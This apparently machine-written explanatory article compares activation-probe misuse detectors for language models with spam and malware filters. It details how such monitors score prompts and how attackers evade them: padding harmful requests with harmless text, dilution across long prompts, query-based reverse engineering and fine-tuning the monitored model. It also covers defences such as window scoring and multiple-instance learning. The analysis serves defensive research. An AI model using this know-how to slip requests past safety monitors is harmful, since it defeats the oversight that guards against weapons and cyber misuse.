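# Evading activation-based misuse detectors: what spam and malware filtering teaches

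## What is an activation-based misuse detector, and how is it like a spam filter?

An activation-based misuse detector is a small classifier that screens requests to a large language model, such as Claude or Gemini, for signs of dangerous use. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request, whereas an ordinary content filter takes the text of the request. AI companies use these detectors mainly against requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They combine the detectors with other safeguards, chiefly training the model to refuse, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to decline.

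In its simplest form, the detector multiplies each number in the model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Many spam filters of the early 2000s did the same with the words of an email, and spammers made money by getting past them. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Researchers have since built up a long record of which attacks succeed and which defences last, first for spam and later for malware. How much of that record applies to language models depends on how closely their misuse detectors resemble these filters.

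### Activations and the linear probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model (large models have dozens) produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A single activation seldom means anything to a person, but a weighted sum of many often tracks a recognisable property of the text, such as its subject or whether it asks for something harmful.

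An activation probe, or probe for short, is a small classifier that reads activations. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations for a token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add the products. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. Researchers often pass the score through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. The sigmoid keeps scores in the same order, so for a single score it changes the scale of the threshold and nothing else.

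To find w and b, developers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and fit the weights that best separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. This doesn't change the language model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Developers also choose which activations to use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used those from one layer in the middle of Google's model, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long list.

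A prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand scores, which the detector must combine into one verdict. The simplest way is to take their mean. Since the mean of many weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the means, a mean-scored probe is still a linear classifier of the whole prompt. But a short harmful passage in a long document hardly moves the mean. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore also tried an exponential moving average, in which the running value after each token is half the new token's score plus half the old running value. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. An isolated token scoring 1 lifts the running value from 0 to 0.5, after which it decays. Three such tokens in a row lift it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The prompt's final score is the highest running value, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag the run of three but not the isolated token.

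Scoring every token also complicates training, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, that paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, and ordinary training would push its score towards an uninformative 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by averaging scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and giving most weight in training to the places where the probe's score was highest. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This suits a detector that runs while the model is still writing, where a single flag can cut off the rest of the answer.

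Some probes are not linear. Kramár and colleagues selected a design for Gemini that passes the activations through a small neural network, then weights the tokens by a learned measure of relevance. Findings about linear filters apply most directly to linear probes such as Anthropic's, and only by analogy to designs like this one.

Probes need very little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters as the classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, who probed a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, found that this took about a millionth of the computation of the language-model monitors they compared.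 Such savings matter commercially. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of serving Sonnet by roughly a quarter.

### Spam filters as weighted sums

Three standard kinds of text filter have the same form as the linear probe. In each, x is a list of word counts, with one entry for every word in the filter's vocabulary.

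A naive Bayes filter starts from two sets of frequencies: how often each word occurs in spam, and how often in legitimate mail. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by one ratio for each word it contains: the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. (The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class.) Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

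log odds of spam = log(prior odds) + Σ count × log(frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate mail)

This score has the form w·x + b. Each word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, and b is the logarithm of the prior odds of spam. A word ten times as common in spam gets a weight of about +2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail gets about −2.3. A threshold of zero flags any message that is more likely than not to be spam.

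A maximum entropy filter, called logistic regression when there are two classes, sets the probability of spam equal to the sigmoid of w·x + b. It fits all the weights together, so two words that always occur side by side do not count double as they would under naive Bayes. A linear probe fitted in the usual way is the same classifier with activations in place of word counts. A linear support vector machine also flags a message when w·x + b is positive, but it chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes, with some allowance for examples on the wrong side. All three methods give the attacker a weighted sum to evade, and differ only in how they choose the weights.

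Here is a toy filter with five words and invented weights, a constant of −1 and a threshold of 0:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pills | +2.5 |
| winner | +2.0 |
| free | +1.5 |
| thesis | −1.5 |
| meeting | −2.0 |

The advertisement "Free pills for every winner" scores 1.5 + 2.5 + 2.0 − 1 = 5.0, so the filter flags it. "The thesis meeting is at noon" scores −4.5 and passes. But the filter wrongly flags a hospital pharmacist's note, "The free pills for the trial have arrived", which scores 3.0, and misses the scam "Winner! Book your meeting today", which scores −1.0.

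The pharmacist's note is a false positive and the scam is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but tends to raise the second. At a threshold of 4 the pharmacist's note passes, but so does the advertisement "Free pills today", which also scores 3.0. No weights could separate the two messages, because their five counts are identical. Researchers call the real emails, programs or prompts the problem space, and the numbers that the classifier receives the feature space. The two messages are different in problem space but occupy the same point in feature space.

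### Why rare misuse demands few false alarms

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless, so even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, from simulated conversations, that about 86 in every million turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would contain output that breaks the company's harassment policy. In a million turns, a detector that caught all 86 but had a false positive rate of 1% would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At 0.1%, about one in thirteen would be correct. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before correct flags were nearly as common as false alarms. Serious attempts to get help with weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment, so at the same false positive rate an even larger share of flags would be wrong.

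Researchers therefore judge probes at low false positive rates, where the usual summary statistics can overstate their performance. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do real harm. Their best designs scored above 0.91 on a common measure, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the probes caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases, while a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted to do the same job caught about 55%.

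Some users may also face more errors than an average rate suggests. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble those of professionals who defend computer systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did in their comparison.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes uncertain or suspicious cases to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so developers can set the probe's threshold low. In the Anthropic system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. A detector that must almost never flag harmless users needs a higher threshold, which makes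 it easier to evade. In the toy filter, an advertisement scoring 5.0 has to shed five points to get under a threshold of 0, but only one to get under a threshold of 4.

### Who has deployed probes

At the start of 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes in production. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's cascade, whose first stage is a linear probe, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

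The practice spread during the year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse. The probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So that outside testers could attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, Anthropic trained a new probe on that model's activations with the same data. It needed a new probe because a probe's weights are specific to one model's activations, whereas a word-count filter can move from one mail server to another unchanged.

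In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5 with one change, which implies that Opus 5 has the probe too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, from the same month, describes "newly added activation classifiers" on the models Sol and Terra, which can intervene while an answer is still being generated. Activation classifiers include small neural networks as well as linear probes. In a September post about its preparations for the model Astra, OpenAI listed these classifiers among the changes that had made its GPT-5.6 safeguards more robust against cyber abuse.

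False positives are still a problem for such systems. In September, Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some benign requests, though fewer than Fable 5's had at launch, in exchange for a wider safety margin.

### What an attacker may know and do

A claim that a detector is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can access. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning method and the fitted weights. An attacker with full knowledge has all four, and researchers test against this worst case even when no real attacker could know that much. An attacker without the weights may train a surrogate classifier on similar data to approximate the target, then try out changes on the surrogate. An attacker with query access can test guesses on the real system by submitting inputs and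 observing something of the response.

| Access | Against a spam filter | Against a probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | General idea of which words look like spam | General idea of what the company forbids |
| Surrogate classifier | A filter trained on the attacker's own mail collection | A probe trained on some other model's activations |
| Queries | A mailbox behind the same filter | An account with the service, where refusals are visible |
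| Full knowledge | The filter's word list and weights | The weights of both the model and the probe |
| Fine-tuning | No counterpart | The ability to train the monitored model further on data of one's own |

Even attackers in the first row know something about the system. Biggio and Roli call attackers who can only query a system "zero knowledge", but add that any user knows what task the classifier performs, and so knows roughly what kind of data its makers trained it on and what kinds of change could affect it. A user who queries a cascade learns at most the whole system's verdict, not the probe's own score.

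A customer who fine-tunes a language model changes the computation that produces the probe's inputs, while the probe's weights stay the same. Spammers had no comparable access, since they could not change how a filter counted words.

Most of what attackers do with their access falls into two categories. One is evasion, which means changing a malicious input so that a trained classifier labels it harmless. In the toy filter, "Free pills today" scores 3.0, but adding "thesis" and "meeting" at the bottom lowers the score to −0.5, and the message gets through. This is called the good-word attack, and spammers combined it with misspelling the words that gave them away. Biggio and Roli recount that, from 2005, some spammers bypassed the filter's features altogether by moving their message into an attached image, where a word-counting filter couldn't read it.

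Poisoning means tampering with the data a classifier or model learns from, so that it learns the wrong weights. A spammer might poison a filter that keeps learning from its users by getting junk accepted as legitimate mail. Probes trained on synthetic examples give outsiders less opportunity to do this. Fine-tuning the monitored model is closer to poisoning than to evasion because it changes what that model has learned, even though the probe's training data stays clean.

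A detector can also get worse without an attacker, because what users send changes over time, which is called data drift. People take up new slang, or start pasting whole code repositories into a chat window. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training directly on long prompts to get similar results raised training costs more than tenfold. A rise in missed cases after launch is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Retraining on examples of the new traffic may fix drift, but an evader can respond to each retraining with another change.

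### Where the comparison breaks down

A spammer chooses the words that the filter counts. Adding a word raises only that word's count by one, so a spammer who knows its weight can predict how the score will change. Someone writing a prompt can't set any activation directly. The text first passes through many layers of computation, and one added word can shift thousands of activations by amounts that depend on the words around it. So although the probe is linear in the activations, its score is far from linear in the prompt. With a closed model, the writer also can't see the activations, because they never leave the company's servers.

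Another reason to expect the prompt writer's task to be harder is that the probe reads the same activations that produce the answer. A disguise thorough enough to remove every trace of a dangerous request from them might also remove what the model needs to respond usefully. This would be an adversarial cost, a loss the attacker suffers by changing the input, just as a spammer weakens a sales pitch by misspelling half of it. Disguises aimed at Anthropic's older text-based classifiers did make the model less useful, by widely varying amounts. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied two of them to a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They expected attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

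The shared activations may also help the attacker. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model being attacked, so an input that disrupts the model's usual behaviour also changes the probe's inputs. Their tests could not show whether this was true, because the people who wrote the attack prompts had been targeting other models and didn't know about the probes.

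## Does padding with harmless text defeat a probe as it defeated spam filters?

Padding is the simplest way to disguise a malicious message, because the attacker only adds harmless text. It got past the linear spam filters of the early 2000s, and it also gets past the simplest activation probes, which average their scores over the whole prompt, though for a slightly different reason. Probes that score a prompt by its most suspicious short passage resist padding much better, but they tend to raise more false alarms.

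### Good words against two spam filters

The standard measurements come from Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They tested both filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first days of May. Each filter had weights for just under 290,000 features, mostly words. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though some of it came from users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

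To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any list of added words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. For example, if the words on a spammer's list have an average weight of −0.02, the spammer needs 50 words.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words count as good. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters, because their average weight was positive. Spam already made up most email, and much of it contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to come from spam than from legitimate email. Common English words did better, but with most word lists the spammer needed more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. Adding 112 of these would get half of the blocked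 spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 would get half past the maximum entropy filter.

Those two figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it is, because each comes from whichever source of English worked best. The 112 words came from Reuters news articles and the 149 from Usenet discussion groups. Against the maximum entropy filter, the attacker would have needed 735 words from the Reuters list. A spammer without feedback would not know which list to use.

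Lowd and Meek simulated an attacker who could find good words without guessing, by sending test messages and seeing whether the filter blocked them. They compared a quick search, which stopped once it had found enough good words, with a longer search for the best ones.

| Words needed to get half of blocked spam through | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no queries | 112 | 149 |
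| Quick search | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Longer search | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate, but it was much more vulnerable to an attacker who could send it queries. Maximum entropy fits all its weights together to separate the training messages as well as it can, which led it to put very heavy weights on a few telling words. After rescaling, its most legitimate-looking word had a weight of −0.63, so adding that word alone provided almost two thirds of the score change needed to disguise the median spam message. The most extreme word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of only −0.13.

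The average negative weight, however, was almost the same in both filters, at about −0.02. An attacker who guesses will mostly pick words of middling weight and so gain little from the few extreme ones, which an attacker who can query the filter can find. Lowd and Meek checked this explanation by retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, although the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

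A linear probe fitted by logistic regression learns its weights the same way the maximum entropy filter does, so high accuracy on ordinary prompts is no evidence that it is robust. The filter's particular weakness applies less directly to the probe, because a prompt writer can't change one heavily weighted activation without changing others.

Appended text has also defeated a commercial detector that was not linear. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Skylight Cyber got more than 83% of 384 malicious files past Cylance's neural-network antivirus engine in July 2019 by appending strings from a harmless program. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. Within days it issued a fix that added tamper checks and removed the most easily manipulated features, but the CERT Coordination Center, in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019),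 expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, found that earlier studies of spam-filter evasion had concentrated mainly on adding good words.

### Why averaging hides a short request

A mean-scored linear probe gives a prompt of n tokens the score

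score = (1/n) × Σ s_j

where s_j is the probe's score for token j. Suppose the probe flags any prompt whose score is above 0. A harmful request of ten tokens, each scoring +4, scores +4 on its own and the probe flags it. If the same ten tokens sit among 990 harmless tokens that each score −1, the mean is (10 × 4 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.95, and the prompt passes.

Padding a mean-scored probe takes less care than the good-word attack did. A spam filter of the kind Lowd and Meek tested adds up the weights of the words in a message, so neutral words change nothing and the spammer must find words with negative weights. The failure of random dictionary words showed that this padding had to be chosen with some care. When a probe averages its token scores, every token that scores below the threshold lowers the result, and ordinary source code was enough.

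### Long prompts in the Gemini study

The evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their small training set of about 3,200 examples was nearly all short prompts, with 41 attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, also made up of short prompts. They used the same set to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

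The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the training data. To make long-context attacks, they placed a harmful request at the start or end of a large body of source code, or just before the last repository. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way from ordinary coding questions, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. Another test set contained synthetic conversations about security that resemble a gradually escalating attack but never become malicious.

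| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 26.25% |
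| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 29.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 13.51% |

The mean-scored linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The same kind of probe, scored by its highest exponential moving average (second row of the table), missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. It flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts, so it was not simply flagging everything long. The harmful tokens must therefore still have scored high amid all that code, and taking the mean hid them.

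The moving average flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. A run of three or four attack-like tokens can set it off, and a long conversation about security probably contains several such runs. The published percentages fit a test set of only 61 conversations, of which the probe would have flagged 46. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 63% and 84%. Even 63% would be too high to use the probe alone to decide what security professionals may ask.

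Kramár and colleagues tested the effect of longer inputs, not an attack. They assembled the long prompts automatically, and nobody chose the code to lower a probe's score or tried again after being caught. A mean-scored probe would therefore miss harmful requests in long prompts even if no user were trying to evade it. A probe that fails on accidental padding will certainly fail on deliberate padding too, but the rolling-window probe's 3.03% miss rate could be higher against someone trying to evade it. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested deliberate dilution directly on an open model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, and found that a harm probe with a suitable threshold still flagged the diluted harmful prompts.

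The linear rows in the table may also understate how well linear probes can perform. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public classification tasks, where their linear probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one with a median probability of 0.814. Ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attributed the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. Better settings would probably have lowered some of the error rates, but even a well-fitted probe that averages a million scores would miss a request of a few dozen tokens.

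### Dilution or length?

A long prompt could weaken a detector even without diluting the harmful text, for instance because models may process very long inputs less well. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated the two effects for guardrails, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. One set of tests surrounded an unsafe passage with neutral text from Wikipedia. Another filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, which kept the length the same without diluting the unsafe content.

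As texts with Wikipedia padding grew from 256 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe texts that the guardrails caught fell from 76% to 25%. With repetition instead of padding, it fell from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore caused some of the drop seen with padding, but dilution caused most of it. The 15 guardrail configurations varied widely. WildGuard caught 86% of unsafe texts at the shortest length and almost none at the longest, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%.

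None of these guardrails takes a plain average of token scores, but they have a similar problem. Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention, which divides a fixed total weight among the tokens. In the six guardrails whose internals Chen and colleagues examined, the unsafe passage's share of that weight at the moment of decision fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a related effect in Llama 3, a general-purpose model, which found fewer of the harmful sentences in a prompt as the researchers added harmless ones.

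Replacing a probe with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee protection against padding. In the Gemini study, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%. Chen and colleagues instead changed the procedure. They cut the text into chunks and had the guardrail judge each one, so that the harmful passage made up a larger share of the text being judged. With chunk settings matched to the length of the text, this improved the average result of the six guardrails by 22% across five benchmarks.

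### Scoring the worst passage

The fix for probes follows the same idea. Instead of averaging over the whole prompt, the probe reports the score of its most suspicious part. The simplest version takes the highest single token score:

score = max over j of s_j

In the example above this gives +4 however much padding surrounds the request. But it also means that one freak token can condemn an entire prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues gave this as their reason for averaging scores over neighbouring tokens. A compromise, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), takes the mean within every window of k consecutive tokens and reports the highest:

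score = max over t of (1/k) × (s_{t−k+1} + … + s_t)

With windows of ten tokens, one window covers exactly the harmful request and has a mean score of +4, compared with the overall mean of −0.95. Adding another million harmless tokens would bring the overall mean closer to −1 but leave the highest window mean at +4. A single outlier token at +4 among tokens at −1 would give its window a mean of only −0.5, so the probe would not flag it.

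Kramár and colleagues built more elaborate versions for Gemini. In the one they call MultiMax, a small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. Several sets of learned weights, v_1 to v_H, then each pick out the token to which they respond most strongly:

score = Σ over h of (max over j of v_h·y_j)

The design they selected for further tests combines this lesson with rolling windows. Within each window of ten tokens it computes a weighted average,

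window score = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

where v_j is now the token's own score and α_j is a positive, learned measure of how relevant the token is. The highest window score decides the verdict.

An attention probe without windows takes the same weighted average over the whole prompt, and the table shows that this worked badly on long prompts. The arithmetic is easier to follow for a close relative, the softmax probe, which weights each token by e raised to the power of its score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes that this emphasises the highest-scoring tokens while remaining differentiable, which the usual training methods require. Such weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. In the example, each harmful token gets a weight of about 54.6 and each harmless one about 0.37, so the ten harmful tokens outweigh the 990 harmless ones and the prompt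 scores about +2. If harmless padding extends the prompt to 100,000 tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones and the score falls to about −0.93.

A maximum has the opposite problem, because every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and separate windows are independent, then a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 100 separate windows, has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 separate windows and about a 59% chance. Real windows are not independent, but false alarms still become more likely as prompts get longer, so a threshold chosen on short prompts will be too low for long ones. One of the larger MultiMax probes missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

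Averaging within windows brought false alarms back down. The rolling-window probe flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts and missed 3.03% of long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues obtained similar results by training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute. Both probes still missed more than a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

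Maximum scoring protects against padding only to the extent that the padding leaves the harmful tokens' scores unchanged. Unlike the word scores in a word-count filter, those scores depend partly on the text that came before. The low miss rates in the Gemini study suggest that a large amount of ordinary code doesn't change the scores much, but they are weaker evidence about text chosen to lower the scores.

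### Multiple-instance learning

Spam researchers had the same idea almost two decades earlier. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, borrowed a method from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if any of them binds to the target. In multiple-instance learning, each training example is a bag of instances, and only the bag has a label. The bag is positive if at least one instance is positive, and negative otherwise.

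Jorgensen and colleagues treated an email as a bag of parts. Their filter gives each part a probability of being spam, p_j, using the sigmoid of a weighted sum as in ordinary logistic regression. It then combines the parts:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

If a message's sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.95 and its padding has a probability of 0.01, the multiple-instance formula gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.95. A filter that added up the log odds of the two parts would get about 0.16 and let the message through. With the multiple-instance formula, a harmless part can never lower the result, but it can raise it slightly, so false alarms build up here too. A hundred harmless parts at 0.01 each give a combined probability of 0.63.

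They sorted 36,674 emails by date into 11 batches, trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches. They set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam. The table shows the share of all spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words in half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
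| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Multiple-instance, email cut into two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Multiple-instance, words sorted by spamminess | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Since half of the spam had no padding, a filter that caught 50% of the spam probably missed nearly all the padded messages. The best multiple-instance filter lost less than four percentage points without having trained on any padded mail.

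The results depended heavily on how the filter divided a message. Cutting it in half helped when the padding was short, but a long block of good words spilled into both halves. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message, the share of spam caught fell to 50.6%. The more successful method ignored position and sorted words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, which kept the good words separate. But in an extreme test, the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the filter's vocabulary, and added every known good word to every spam message. The best filter still caught 74.3% of the spam, but almost a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate, and the researchers judged all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

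Another of their experiments helps to explain the false alarms in the Gemini study. They discarded the neutral and legitimate-looking words and classified messages on the spam-like words alone. Adding good words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of spam, even without an attack. The good words that spammers add are also evidence that a legitimate message is legitimate. A probe that looks only at the few most suspicious tokens ignores similar evidence, such as surrounding discussion showing that a security question is defensive.

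More recent work applies multiple-instance learning to language models, with tokens as the instances. *Safe responses matter* (2026) uses it to detect harmful answers and softens the rule so that an answer counts as harmful only if enough of its tokens look harmful. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses it to detect false statements in long answers. It found that taking the maximum over tokens beat taking the mean, and that the gap widened as answers got longer. On Mistral-Nemo, the gap grew from 8.1 points to 12.1 when the length limit rose from 256 tokens to 1,024.

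The best probe design can be different for short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared ways of reading activations on texts of at most 512 tokens, using the same 0-to-1 ranking measure as above. A probe that read only the last token scored 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. A developer who chooses a design by testing it on short prompts may therefore choose badly for long ones. In the Gemini study, the plain attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks, fewer than the mean-scored linear probe did, but it missed 87.88% of long ones.

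## How much can an attacker learn by querying a linear classifier?

Padding works with little or no knowledge of the detector. An attacker who can send test messages and see which get through can learn a great deal about a linear filter. Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that such an attacker can find a way to disguise a message with close to the smallest possible change, using a manageable number of tests. Their proof relies on assumptions that suit spam filters better than activation probes, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could evade a probe this way.

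### An attacker with full knowledge

The theory began with an attacker who doesn't need to query the filter because he already knows its weights. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each try to maximise their own gains. It assumed that the spammer knew the filter's weights and every gain and loss in the game. The spammer can then calculate which changes would bring a message under the threshold while losing him the fewest points, and make them if he would lose less than he gains from getting the message through. In the paper's experiments, he gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. In the simplest version he lost one point for each added word, so adding more than 20 words was not worthwhile.

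They also built a filter that expects such disguises. For each incoming message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that passes the filter only because it contains a few very good words now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look the same.

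The researchers tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives results for the version in which blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer could do | Spam that ordinary naive Bayes missed | Spam that the adversary-aware filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not tested |
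| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words of up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The adversary-aware filter caught about as much padded spam as the ordinary filter caught undisguised spam. It blocked no legitimate mail in the two padding versions, while the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. Dalvi and colleagues explained that a spammer would rarely send obvious spam undisguised, so a message that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be legitimate.

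But the recovery depends on the spammer behaving exactly as predicted. The sum covers only the smallest disguise that works for each message, so a spammer who added more good words than necessary would not fit the prediction. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Good words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam and stopped helping messages pass the filter, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon became good words again.

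### Replacing knowledge with queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a fully informed attacker unrealistic. They asked what an attacker could achieve by experiment, and named this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not the weights. The attacker starts with one flagged message and one that passes, and can submit any combination of feature values to learn whether the classifier flags it.

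The attacker also has an ideal message x*, the spam that would sell best if no filter existed, and loses something with every departure from it. Lowd and Meek mostly used linear costs:

cost(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − x*_i|

Here a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. In an advertisement, this cost would be high for removing the product's name and low for removing most other words. With uniform costs, every a_i is 1, so the total cost is the number of changes. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest total cost of any message that the classifier passes.

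In the five-word toy filter, adding "thesis" and "meeting" got "Free pills today" through. No single change would have worked, because the most effective one, removing "pills", lowers the score of 3.0 by only 2.5. If each change has a cost of 1, the minimal adversarial cost is therefore 2.

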